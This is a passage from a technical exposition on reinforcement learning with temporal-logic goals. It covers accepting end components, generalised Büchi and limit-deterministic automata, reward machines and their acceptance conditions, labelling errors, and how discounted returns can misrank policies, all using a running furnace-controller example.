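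$$\max_{\pi} \Pr(\varphi \text{ holds}) \;=\; \max_{\pi^{\times}} \Pr(\text{reach an accepting end component}),$$

provided that the automaton is good for MDPs. In one direction, suppose the agent has reached an accepting end component. It can stay there and pick at random among the permitted actions. Every state in the component then recurs infinitely often with probability 1, including the accepting one.

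The other direction considers the states and actions that recur forever in a run of any policy. If an action recurs forever and can lead to some state with positive probability, that state also recurs forever with probability 1. The recurring states and actions therefore form an end component. If the run is accepting, this component contains an accepting state, so the run has reached an accepting end component. Hahn and colleagues add that the agent can achieve the maximum with a positional policy that doesn't randomise. This policy maximises the probability of reaching an accepting end component and, once inside, cycles through accepting states.

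This turns a question about infinite runs into a small calculation. Let v be the best probability of success from (cold, waiting) and u the best from (warm, waiting). With gentle heating,

$$v = 0.5\,u + 0.49\,v, \qquad u = 0.8 + 0.2\,v,$$

which gives v = 40/41, or about 0.976. Heating at full power gives about 0.938, so the agent should heat gently, try to lock the door, and declare once it is locked. If it declares as soon as the temperature enters the band, the product's acceptance probability is only about 0.784, because a disturbance can still follow.

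Whether a set of states forms an end component depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the lock had a one-in-a-million chance each minute of slipping open and letting the temperature drop, (locked, holding) would no longer be an end component, and the best satisfaction probability for FG *band* would fall from 0.976 to 0.

Reaching an accepting end component is also not enough. Suppose the controller can inspect the sensor or skip the inspection each minute. Under GF *check*, the whole product is an accepting end component, but the controller also stays inside it by skipping every inspection. Skipping forever forms a smaller, non-accepting end component within the accepting one. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* points out that a reward given simply for being in an accepting end component would be the same whether the controller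 keeps inspecting or always skips.

### Wrong declarations

Someone who knows all the transition probabilities can find the accepting end components first and work backwards, which makes it trivial to choose when to declare. A learner has to find the right moment by trial. In the plant, it may declare at *warm* several times before learning that *locked* is the better place, and each wrong declaration spoils the rest of the episode.

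Larger formulas make the choice harder. In one standard construction, the jump selects a subset of the states that an underlying nondeterministic automaton could have reached. Ten reachable states have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Hahn and colleagues propose "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs and never offer more than two successors for a given label. They also look for automata that allow fewer wrong choices and give more chances to correct them, and report that both properties helped in their learning experiments.

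An automaton for FG *band* must limit how many times the agent can withdraw a declaration after an excursion and make a new one. With unlimited retries, the agent could visit "holding" infinitely often on a run that keeps leaving the band, so the automaton would accept runs that satisfy only GF *band*. A designer can safely allow a fixed number of retries, such as three, by adding a fresh "waiting" and "holding" state for each.

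### Several recurrence conditions at once

Suppose the plant has two sensors, A and B, and the operator wants inspections of both to continue forever. The formula is GF *checkA* ∧ GF *checkB*. A generalised Büchi automaton has several accepting sets F₁, …, Fₙ and accepts a run if the run visits each set infinitely often. If the sets contain transitions instead of states, one automaton state is enough here, with the *checkA* transitions in F₁ and the *checkB* transitions in F₂.

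An automaton with a single state has no memory, though. If the controller can inspect only one sensor per minute and the plant's state doesn't change, the product state is the same every minute, so a deterministic positional policy inspects the same sensor forever. Choosing the sensor by coin flip each minute would satisfy the formula with probability 1, but standard methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the best, usually end with a fixed choice.

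Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, add a vector of n bits that records which sets have been visited. All the bits start at 0. A transition in Fⱼ sets bit j to 1, and it counts as accepting only if the bit was 0 before. When all the bits are 1, the vector resets to zeros. In the plant, an inspection of sensor A changes 00 to 10, further inspections of A don't count, and an inspection of B completes the round. Adding the vector doesn't change which runs the automaton accepts.

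They tested this on a simulated robot in a corridor with eight rooms. The robot had to keep entering two of the rooms forever while avoiding four others, a task of the form GF *a* ∧ GF *b* ∧ G ¬*c*. An earlier method rewarded the agent for reaching accepting sets it had not yet visited in the current round, but didn't include its record of visited sets in the product state. It failed because the product state was the same every time the robot stood in the corridor. With the memory vector, Q-learning found a policy that alternated between the two rooms.

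The more traditional solution makes n copies of the automaton's accepting part. A visit to F₁ leads from copy 1 to copy 2, a visit to F₂ leads from copy 2 to copy 3, and so on back to copy 1. This gives an ordinary Büchi automaton, but visits count only in that fixed order. In the corridor, learning with the copies also produced a correct policy, but more slowly than with the memory vector. However, the memory vector needs about (2ⁿ − 1)/n times as many states as the copies, which is 1.5 times for two conditions and about 102 times for ten.

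### The size of the automaton

Deadlines are easy to turn into automata because they only need counters. To enforce "back in the band within five minutes", an automaton counts consecutive minutes out of the band from 0 to 5 and moves to a sink at 6. Requiring an inspection in every 60-minute window takes another counter with 60 values. Tracking both takes 6 × 60 = 360 states plus a sink, so the product with a 100-state plant would have about 36,000 states.

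The worst case for LTL is far larger. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, translate formulas into nondeterministic Büchi automata of singly exponential size, and into deterministic Rabin automata and LDBAs of doubly exponential size. No translation can achieve a lower order of growth. As an example of doubly exponential growth, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 at n = 3 and about 4.3 billion at n = 5. Hahn and colleagues show that no other Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs avoids this growth, since a faster construction would contradict known lower bounds for checking LTL formulas on MDPs.

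The doubly exponential bound also applies to deterministic parity automata, which assign a number to each state and accept a run according to whether the dominant number among those that recur is odd or even. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017), in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, obtain this bound by first translating the formula into an LDBA. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) obtains the same bound for formulas that can also refer to the past, such as "an inspection has taken place since the last alarm".

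A run may visit only a few of these states, so an agent can save work by building the automaton as it goes. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* for an agent that has to follow formulas it may not have seen in training. Each automaton state is labelled with a "main formula" that describes what remains to be done. For F *red* ∧ FG *yellow*, once the agent visits a red zone, FG *yellow* remains. The agent can use the label to learn something about a state it has never seen, and the program can compute the next state without constructing the rest.

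GF *check* remains GF *check* after every inspection, so the main formula alone is not enough to track recurrence. The construction adds a breakpoint formula, here F *check*. Whenever an inspection satisfies it, the automaton registers an accepting visit and resets the breakpoint formula.

Abate and colleagues compared their method, SemLTL, with DeepLTL, an earlier method that builds the whole automaton and searches its accepting paths. The table gives results, averaged over five training runs, for a simulated robot moving among coloured zones. "Reach and stay" tasks end in an FG condition, "patrol" tasks repeat a series of visits while avoiding a hazard, and "react" tasks require responses to recurring triggers.

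| Task | States in full automaton | States built by SemLTL | Accepting visits, DeepLTL | Accepting visits, SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and stay | 34 | 7.3 | 914 ± 862 | 2,503 ± 497 |
| Patrol | 45 | 6.3 | 2.13 ± 1.45 | 2.44 ± 0.44 |
| React | 38 | 7.0 | no action within 600 seconds | 3.73 ± 0.80 |

The saving in states is clear, and the "react" tasks show that it can determine whether a method works at all. The visit counts are weaker evidence about satisfaction probability. In a stay task, every step in "holding" counts as a visit, so an average of 2,503 could come from an agent that always stays for a while, or from one that stays very long in some episodes and never settles in others. Two or three completed patrols in a finite episode are also weak evidence that the robot would patrol forever.

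An automaton state can fail to show which part of a specification was violated. Once the plant is damaged, the automaton for the full conjunction is in its sink, whatever the temperature. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, instead mark each subformula as true, false or open at every step. Such a tracker would show damage as the violation and keep a separate entry for the temperature. Their method uses the finite-sequence version of LTL. They illustrate it with small examples and don't report learning results for infinite-horizon goals. On an infinite run, the entries for GF *check* and FG *band* would stay open forever, because no finite record can establish whether either formula is true or false.

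### Labels have to be right

All these constructions assume a correct labelling function. The designer does not need to know how the plant responds to the furnace, but must be able to tell at each minute whether *band*, *check* and *dmg* are true.

Small labelling errors can have large effects over an infinite run. Suppose the thermometer wrongly reports "out of band" with probability one in a million each minute, independently. After the agent has declared, a single false report sends the automaton to "failed". The probability of at least one false report is about 41% over a year and 1 over an infinite run. Labelling errors can also make a bad controller appear to meet the specification. If the software sets *check* to true whenever it requests an inspection, the labels can satisfy GF *check* even when the sensor is disconnected and no inspection ever takes place.

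Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, handle uncertain observations by labelling the controller's beliefs (its current probabilities for each possible state). The proposition *band* could then mean "the temperature is in the band with probability above 0.8". The controller can always compute this label, but the goal has changed. If the controller assigns probability 0.9 to the temperature being in the band every minute, and its estimates are accurate, FG *band* holds for the beliefs while the real temperature is out of the band about one minute in ten. The product also has infinitely many states, because every probability distribution over the plant's states is a possible belief, so the finite-state argument for end components no longer applies directly.

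## Reward machines for tasks that never end

An automaton accepts or rejects a whole infinite run, but a learning algorithm needs a number after every step. A reward machine provides that number. It reads labels one at a time, as an automaton does, and outputs a reward for each, which can depend on what it has read before. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, refine a definition that they first proposed in 2018. In its simplest form, a reward machine is

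$$\mathcal{R} = (U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r),$$

where U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the starting state, δ_u(u, σ) is the state that follows u when the machine reads the label σ, and δ_r(u, σ) is the reward for that step. F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. (In a Büchi automaton the same letter stands for the accepting states.) For a task that never ends, F is empty. In the general form each machine state outputs a whole reward function, so the reward can also depend on the plant's state and the controller's action.

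Suppose the plant's operator wants the controller to inspect sensor A, then sensor B, then A again, and so on, and the controller can inspect at most one sensor per minute. A machine with two states can pay 1 for each completed round:

| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| need A | contains *checkA* | need B | 0 |
| need A | anything else | need A | 0 |
| need B | contains *checkB* | need A | 1 |
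| need B | anything else | need B | 0 |

Ten minutes of operation might go like this:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor inspected | B | A | none | A | B | B | A | B | none | A |
| State before | need A | need A | need B | need B | need B | need A | need A | need B | need A | need A |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

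The controller inspects sensor B at minutes 4 and 5 but earns a reward only at minute 4, because it hasn't inspected A again in between.

### Learning with the machine's state

If the plant's own state doesn't record past inspections, no reward based only on that state and the current action can produce this table. Standard learning algorithms assume that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property), but the rewards at minutes 4 and 5 violate this assumption.

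The remedy is the product construction used for automata, here called the cross product, which pairs each plant state s with a machine state u. The reward and the next machine state depend only on u and the label, so the pair (s, u) contains all the relevant history. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the cross product earns the same expected discounted return as it does with the original plant and machine. The learner doesn't need to know the plant's transition probabilities because, as Alur and colleagues point out, it can simulate the cross product by taking a step in the plant, reading the label and looking up the machine's next state.

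A machine with finitely many states can distinguish only those histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart. For example, it can't reward an inspection of B exactly when the controller has inspected A more often than B since the plant started, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

The designer wrote the machine, so the learner can also work out what would have happened in machine states it wasn't in. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After a step from s to s′ under action a, with label σ, the learner trains on one experience for every machine state:

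$$\bigl\{\,\bigl((s,\bar u),\; a,\; \delta_r(\bar u,\sigma),\; (s',\delta_u(\bar u,\sigma))\bigr) \;:\; \bar u \in U\,\bigr\}.$$

At minute 0 the controller inspects B while the machine is in "need A", and earns nothing. With ordinary Q-learning, it would learn from this only that inspecting B doesn't help in "need A". CRM adds the experience the controller would have had if the machine had been in "need B", where the same inspection earns 1 and completes a round, so the controller learns something about finishing a round before it has started one.

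The added experiences don't bias learning, because the machine's state doesn't affect how the plant moves, so s′ comes from the correct distribution P(s, a, ·) whatever ū is. Q-learning with CRM therefore converges to an optimal policy under the usual condition that the learner tries every action in every state of the cross product infinitely often. The saving grows with the number of machine states. If a designer adds rewards to the 361-state automaton that tracks both the repair deadline and hourly inspections, each real minute yields 361 experiences. But they all share the same plant transition, so the controller can't learn from CRM about temperatures that the plant has never reached.

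Toro Icarte and colleagues also propose a hierarchical method that learns a separate sub-policy for each transition of the machine. The method can learn quickly, but it may learn a suboptimal policy because each sub-policy completes its transition as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. In their example, a robot fetches coffee from the nearest machine even though a more distant one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

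### One machine, several goals

The round machine gives infinitely many rewards exactly when the controller inspects both sensors infinitely often, which is the condition GF *checkA* ∧ GF *checkB*. However, the machine doesn't specify this condition as a goal, because a reward machine has no acceptance condition. It turns a run into a sequence of numbers, and the designer still has to choose how to add them up.

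Three hypothetical controllers inspect sensors in repeated rounds. The "sprint" controller inspects a sensor every minute and completes ten rounds in 20 minutes, but then a sensor wears out and the controller can't complete any more rounds. The "steady" controller completes a round every ten minutes forever. The "doubling" controller completes rounds at minutes 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, with the gap doubling each time.

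| Controller | Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | Limit average | Probability that rounds never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 4.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 0.59 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Doubling | 2.35 | 0 | 1 |

Each column ranks the controllers differently, although the machine is the same. Discounting ranks the sprint controller first, even though it is the only one that stops inspecting. The limit average ranks the steady controller first but gives the doubling controller the same value as the sprint controller. The satisfaction probability distinguishes the sprint controller from those that inspect forever, but it doesn't depend on how often they inspect. A reward machine therefore specifies a goal only if the designer also says how to combine its rewards.

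### Machines that end and machines that continue

Many reward machines are built for tasks that end. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give every machine an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that can't be undone. They sort traces, the records of episodes, into three kinds: goal traces must end in the accepting state, dead-end traces in the rejecting state, and incomplete traces in neither.

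A maintenance goal is never finished, so it has no goal traces, and even a plant that runs well produces only incomplete ones. This matters when a program infers the reward machine from example traces. Suppose an episode at the plant can end only through damage. A machine with one ordinary state and a rejecting state for damage then classifies every trace correctly, but it leaves out sensors A and B. To recover the inspection rounds, the program needs other evidence, such as the rewards.

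Toro Icarte and colleagues set every reward after a terminal state to zero, so ending an episode also affects what the controller should do. Suppose a reward machine gives −1 for each minute out of the band and treats damage as terminal. The plant starts cold and needs 20 minutes to reach the band. With γ = 0.9, a controller that heats the plant and then holds the temperature scores −8.78. A controller that wrecks the plant in the first minute scores −1, because the penalties stop. If the designer instead makes damage an ordinary state that gives −1 every minute forever, wrecking the plant scores −10, which is worse than heating it.

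### The claim that reward machines have a finite horizon

Shao (2025) writes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that reward machines have the same expressive power as regular expressions, which "can only express finite-horizon properties". If this were true without qualification, reward machines would be the wrong tool for maintenance goals.

The comparison with regular expressions is correct for a single reward, because at any time the machine has read only a finite record, and its state can distinguish only regular sets of records. The same is true of a deterministic Büchi automaton, which can still express recurrence because its acceptance condition applies to the whole infinite sequence of states. A limit average likewise applies to the whole infinite sequence of rewards.

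A simple reward machine can express the goal G ¬*dmg*, which means that damage never occurs. The machine gives a reward of 1 every minute until the first damage and 0 forever after. A run without damage has a limit average of 1, and any other run has a limit average of 0, so a policy's expected limit average is the probability that it satisfies G ¬*dmg*. No fixed number of minutes is always enough to determine whether the goal holds, so this machine expresses more than a finite-horizon property. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves more generally that every ω-regular goal has an optimality-preserving translation to a reward machine with limit-average reward. This result depends on the machine's memory, since a reward function without an internal state isn't always enough.

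Shao cites this result in the next sentence and notes that limit averages differ from the discounted rewards usual in reinforcement learning. The claim is much closer to the truth with discounting, because the finite horizon comes from the discounting and not from the machine. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after minute 1,000 can contribute at most 0.004% of the largest possible return. Alur and colleagues prove that discounted reward machines cannot preserve optimality for every goal, even if the goals are limited to the form "reach this state".

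### Adding an acceptance condition

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) restores an acceptance condition by adding a set of accepting transitions to the machine's usual states and rewards. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, then maximise discounted reward among the policies that achieve this maximum. The machine may be nondeterministic, in which case the agent makes the choices, as it does with a limit-deterministic automaton.

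The main example is a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. An electrical wire hangs across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid it by going from A to B through D and C and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, but with probability 1/5 this permanently disables the robot. If the robot earns a reward for each completed round, the shorter route can make the repair worth the risk.

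The long-run average wouldn't solve this. Suppose the four paths are equally long and the repair takes no time. A full round takes six path lengths on the safe route and four after a successful repair. Over 12 path lengths, the safe robot completes two rounds. The robot that attempts the repair completes three with probability 0.8, or 2.4 on average. Averaging therefore also favours attempting the repair, even though the attempt lowers the chance of patrolling forever from 1 to 0.8. When Hahn and colleagues marked the completion of a round as accepting, Q-learning found the safe patrol. The product had 876 states, and training took 350,000 episodes and 165 seconds.

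To make the problem learnable, they convert the two ranked objectives into a single total reward. The learner starts in one copy of the product, where it collects the machine's ordinary rewards. At each step it moves with probability 1 − λ to a second copy, where λ is the discount factor. In the second copy only accepting transitions matter. Each one has a small chance of ending the process with a bonus f. For suitable settings, the best achievable total is approximately

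$$(\text{best discounted reward}) + f \cdot (\text{best satisfaction probability}),$$

where the first term counts only policies that achieve the second.

The bonus f must be large enough that no gain in ordinary reward can offset a loss in satisfaction probability. If a shortcut adds 5 to the discounted reward but lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.01, f must be above roughly 500. The proof shows that a large enough f exists, but the size needed depends on the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next-best policy's, which is unknown to a learner that doesn't have the transition probabilities.

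An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose that each minute the controller can either produce, which earns 1, or inspect the sensor, which earns 0, and that it must inspect infinitely often. It can always earn slightly more by postponing its first inspection, but it can't postpone it forever. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, a controller that produces for 1,000 minutes and then inspects every minute satisfies the condition with probability 1 and earns within 0.005 of the upper limit of 100. The acceptance condition guarantees that the controller inspects infinitely often, but the discounted reward still determines what it does early on.

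### Wrong labels in a run without an end

As with automata, a single false report can send a reward machine into a sink for good. If the damage detector gives a false alarm with probability 0.001 each minute, independently, the probability that this has happened within 1,000 minutes is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The same detector causes a wrong verdict in only 2% of 20-minute episodes. The reset at the end of each episode also erases the mistake, which would persist in a continuing task.

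Machines without a sink recover from errors, but errors can make a failing controller appear to succeed. Suppose a controller never inspects either sensor, but the software wrongly reports an inspection of each with probability 0.001 per minute. The round machine then records a false round about every 2,000 minutes. The limit average is 0.0005, far below the 0.5 that a controller earns by alternating between the sensors every minute, so the neglect is still detectable. But the false rounds never stop, so the idle controller satisfies the acceptance condition with probability 1.

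The designer can make a sink less fragile by adding one machine state and requiring two consecutive alarms. If errors are independent, the chance of a wrong verdict within 1,000 minutes falls to about 0.1%, but it rises back to 63% after about a million minutes, just under two years. Giving the alarm state an exit is a more lasting solution. If a technician can rule out damage and clear each false alarm within ten minutes, the machine spends only about 1% of its time in false alarm. However, the machine then no longer enforces a strict "never", because a mistaken all-clear would erase its record of real damage.

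Parac and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a probability. Their agent calculates how likely each event is, given the sensor's output, and keeps a belief about which state the machine is in. Suppose the plant's agent assumes a 1 in 100,000 chance of damage each minute, and the detector never misses damage but has the same false-alarm rate of 0.001. A single alarm then raises the probability of damage to only about 1%.

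This only delays the problem. If the agent updates its belief one label at a time, probability that enters a sink never leaves it. In 100,000 minutes, or 69 days, the detector gives about 100 false alarms. Each one moves about 1% of the remaining probability into the sink, so by then the agent assigns damage a probability of about 63%, even if the plant is intact. To correct this, the agent would need to reassess earlier alarms using later evidence, such as a furnace that still heats normally.

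Noise also makes it harder to infer a machine from data. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, 63% of 1,000-step records contain at least one wrong label, so a learner that must explain every record will build sensor errors into the task. Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, instead assigns each record a penalty and looks for the machine that minimizes its length plus the penalties for the records it leaves unexplained. If a doubtful record carries a penalty of 3 but explaining it would add 5 to the machine's length, the learner leaves it unexplained. When the agent produces a record that appears not to fit the current machine, the program learns a new one. In their tests, Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines and better than an agent that used a recurrent neural network for memory. These tests used machines with accepting and rejecting states, so they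 provide little evidence about errors that accumulate in a task that never ends.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function. Its machines test the environment's state directly with formulas such as 18 ≤ temperature ≤ 22. Given such a machine, the paper's version of Q-learning updates all machine states after each step, much as CRM does, and converges under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. A second algorithm also learns the machine. It starts with a single state and looks for a new machine whenever the predicted rewards differ from the observed ones. For the plant, the first completed round would provide such a mismatch. The task doesn't have to end for this to work, but the environment must already give the right rewards. The new machine must also agree with all the mismatches collected so far, so one wrong reward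 can distort it. A thermometer that reads 22.1 when the temperature is 21.9 triggers the wrong transition whether the threshold is in a labelling function or in the machine.

Noisy observations can also break the Markov property that the cross product was meant to restore. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives the condition for machines that read observations instead of true states: the current observation, machine state and action must together predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. The round machine doesn't meet this condition if the thermometer is noisy, because earlier readings help predict the next one and the machine doesn't store them.

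In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer both the machine and its labelling function without seeing any labels or rewards. They assume they know the environment's dynamics and how an expert acts after each history of states. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. For example, an expert controller that alternates between sensor stations A and B sometimes heads for A and sometimes for B from the same corridor, which shows that its choice depends on which station it visited last. A constraint solver then searches for a machine and labels that separate all such pairs of histories.

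They prove that histories of length

$$l^{*} = |S| \cdot u_{\max}^{2}$$

are long enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. If a solution exists for histories up to this length, one also exists for every greater length. With 100 environment states and at most two machine states, 400 steps are enough. With at most ten machine states, the bound is 10,000. A finite record can be enough here, even though the expert's task never ends, because the machine has limited memory and the expert's policy is known exactly. Checking every history of 400 steps would be impractical in most environments, so they also give a version that requests longer histories a few at a time. The method assumes from the outset that the expert maximises a discounted return, with a bonus for randomness, so it can't reveal whether the expert was discounting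 or averaging.

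## What discounted rewards lose

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted return. A designer who wants the plant never to suffer damage might give the controller a reward of 1 for every minute the plant is intact. A policy that never causes damage gets the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), and a policy that risks damage gets less. So if some policy can avoid damage with certainty, the policies that maximise the return are exactly those that satisfy G ¬*dmg* with probability 1, whatever the discount factor γ. But if every policy carries some risk, maximising the return can select the wrong policy.

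### Damage now or damage later

Suppose the plant has a worn valve and the controller has two options. "Overhaul" replaces the valve in minute 0, which immediately damages the plant with probability 0.05 and otherwise makes it safe forever. "Drift" leaves the valve alone. The plant is intact in minute 0, and damage occurs with probability p in each later minute.

For any p above 0, the probability that the plant is still intact at minute t under drift is (1 − p)^t, which shrinks to 0 as t grows. Drift therefore satisfies G ¬*dmg* with probability 0, while overhaul satisfies it with probability 0.95.

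The discounted returns are

$$V_{\text{overhaul}} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \cdot 0.95 = \frac{0.95}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{drift}} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-p)^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

Drift earns more when 1 − γ > 0.95(1 − γ + γp). Collecting terms gives 0.05(1 − γ) > 0.95γp, which is the same as

$$\gamma < \frac{1}{1+19p}.$$

For p = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.981. The table shows both returns below and above this threshold, and the range of p for which each γ gives the wrong ranking.

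| γ | Overhaul | Drift, p = 0.001 | Drift earns more if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 9.91 | 0.0058 |
| 0.98 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 0.0011 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 91.0 | 0.00053 |
| 0.999 | 950 | 500 | 0.000053 |

Raising γ narrows the range of p for which the controller chooses certain damage later over a 5% risk of damage now. But for every γ below 1, a small enough p still leads to that choice.

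A large penalty for damage doesn't help either. Let T be the minute in which damage occurs, with γ^T = 0 if it never does. A penalty of C lowers a policy's expected return by C · E[γ^T]. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, this reduction is 0.05C for overhaul and about 0.0089C for drift, so drift scores better however large C is. The reward of 1 per intact minute ranks policies the same way, because a run with damage in minute T has a return of (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

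### The discount factor as a random deadline

A discount factor can also be read as the chance that the process continues. Suppose that after each minute the run ends with probability 1 − γ, independently of everything else. Minute t then takes place with probability γ^t, so the discounted return equals the expected plain total of the rewards up to the end. If N is the last minute, then Pr(N = t) = (1 − γ)γ^t, and

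$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(T>t) = \Pr(T>N).$$

Apart from the constant factor 1 − γ, the return is the probability that the plant survives until a random deadline. The run up to that deadline lasts 1/(1 − γ) minutes on average, counting minute 0. At γ = 0.9 this is ten minutes, and the plant survives until the deadline with probability 0.95 under overhaul and 0.991 under drift. Discounting therefore ranks drift above overhaul, which is correct for surviving until the deadline, but that is not the goal the operator asked for.

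In these terms, the controller chooses drift when the average time to damage, 1/p, is more than about 19 times the average deadline. If a designer set the average deadline to thirty years (a γ of about 0.99999994 with one-minute steps), the controller would choose drift only if damage took more than about 570 years on average. An operator who plans to scrap the plant after thirty years might well agree with that choice.

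Even so, a random deadline that averages thirty years differs from a fixed design life of thirty years. The random deadline has about a 10% chance of falling within the first three years and about a 5% chance of falling after ninety years. Earlier damage therefore counts more than later damage, even when both occur within the design life.

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, build random deadlines into the logic itself. In their geometric LTL, each "always", "eventually" or "until" has a constant chance of expiring at every step, which lets a learner approximate the goal in finite time. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) expresses such formulas in ordinary LTL by adding expiration events, which are independent random events at each step. If an event *e* occurs with probability 1 −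 γ each minute, the expiring version of G ¬*dmg* can be written as

$$\neg dmg \;\mathsf{U}\; (\neg dmg \wedge e).$$

This formula requires the plant to be intact up to and including the minute when *e* first occurs. The probability of satisfying it is the survival probability above, so a designer who uses it explicitly chooses a deadline.

### When a reward counts visits

For the recurrence condition GF *check*, the natural reward is 1 per inspection. Suppose the controller can rely on an automatic rig or on a manual routine. With probability 0.5 the rig works and inspects the sensor every minute forever, and otherwise it never inspects at all. The routine inspects the sensor at minutes 0, 100, 200 and so on, without fail. The rig satisfies GF *check* with probability 0.5 and the routine with probability 1. Their returns are

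$$V_{\text{rig}} = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{routine}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{100}}.$$

The rig earns a higher discounted return than the routine when 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹ is above 2, which is true for every γ above about 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the rig earns 5 and the routine about 1. At γ = 0.999, the rig earns 500 and the routine 10.5. As γ approaches 1, the rig's return approaches 50 times the routine's.

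Raising γ doesn't help here, although it did for any particular p in the choice between overhaul and drift. The return is the expected number of inspections before the deadline, and raising γ makes the deadline later, which gives the rig more time to accumulate inspections. Lowering γ below 0.5 reverses the order, but only because the routine happens to start with an inspection. If the routine's first inspection came at minute 99, the rig would have the higher return at every γ.

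The designer could instead reward at most one inspection in each block of 100 minutes. The routine then receives twice as much reward as the rig, as it should. But this works only because the designer knew how often the routine can inspect. If the routine could inspect only once every 1,000 minutes, the rig would again receive more reward for every γ above about 0.993.

Penalties for bad states also add up with each visit. In an example from Littman and colleagues, an agent should reach a goal g without entering a bad state b, written ¬b U g. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads to the goal through a harmless state, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. Action a₁ always fails the task, while a₂ succeeds with probability 1 − p, so a₂ is better for every p below 1.

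Let the reward be 1 on reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The returns are

$$V_{a_1} = 0.64 - 0.8\,r, \qquad V_{a_2} = 0.64\,(1-p) - 4\,p\,r.$$

For p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes a₂ better. For p = 0.3, no positive r makes a₂ better, because the penalty lowers a₂'s expected return by 1.2r and a₁'s by only 0.8r. The expected discounted penalty is smaller for one certain visit to a bad state than for a 30% chance of staying in one forever, even though the formula treats one visit and endless visits as the same failure.

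With a general discount factor γ, a suitable penalty exists only if p, the chance of slipping, is below 1 − γ. A larger γ makes this condition harder to meet because it gives more weight to the endless stay. At γ = 0.99, no penalty works if the chance of slipping is 1% or more.

A single bit of memory solves the problem. Littman and colleagues point out that if the state records whether the agent has already entered a bad state, the reward can penalize only the first visit. A reward machine can also give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal only if the agent has avoided every bad state. Then a₁ yields 0 and a₂ yields 0.64(1 − p), which ranks them correctly for every p below 1. This raises the question of whether a machine with enough memory could also choose correctly between overhaul and drift.

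### Why more memory isn't enough

Alur and colleagues prove that no optimality-preserving translation to discounted reward machines exists, even for the goal "eventually b". Such a translation would construct a reward from the states, actions, initial state, labels and formula without using the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward would also have to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. The proof doesn't assume that the machine is finite, so the result also covers rewards that depend on the entire history.

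They add that the proof is easy to modify for invariants. One way is to use an environment where the controller chooses only once, at the start. Action 1 leads to *running*, where the plant is intact but breaks with probability p in each later minute. Action 2 leads to *damaged* with probability 1 − η and to *safe* with probability η. Both *damaged* and *safe* are permanent, and only *damaged* has the label *dmg*.

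Suppose a translation produces a reward and a discount factor γ for G ¬*dmg* in this environment. The reward may depend on the whole history but must be bounded. We can shift and scale it to lie between 0 and 1, because adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of policies.

First set p = η = 0. Action 1 keeps the plant intact forever, while action 2 damages it at once. Let G_run and G_dmg be the discounted returns of these two runs. Every reward-optimal policy must choose action 1, so

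$$\Delta = G_{\text{run}} - G_{\text{dmg}} > 0.$$

Now make p and η slightly larger than 0. The translation doesn't see these numbers, so the reward and γ stay the same. Under action 1, the history at step t differs from the run that stays in *running* forever only if the plant has already broken, which has probability at most tp. When the histories differ, the reward for that step changes by at most 1. Action 1 therefore has a value V₁ with

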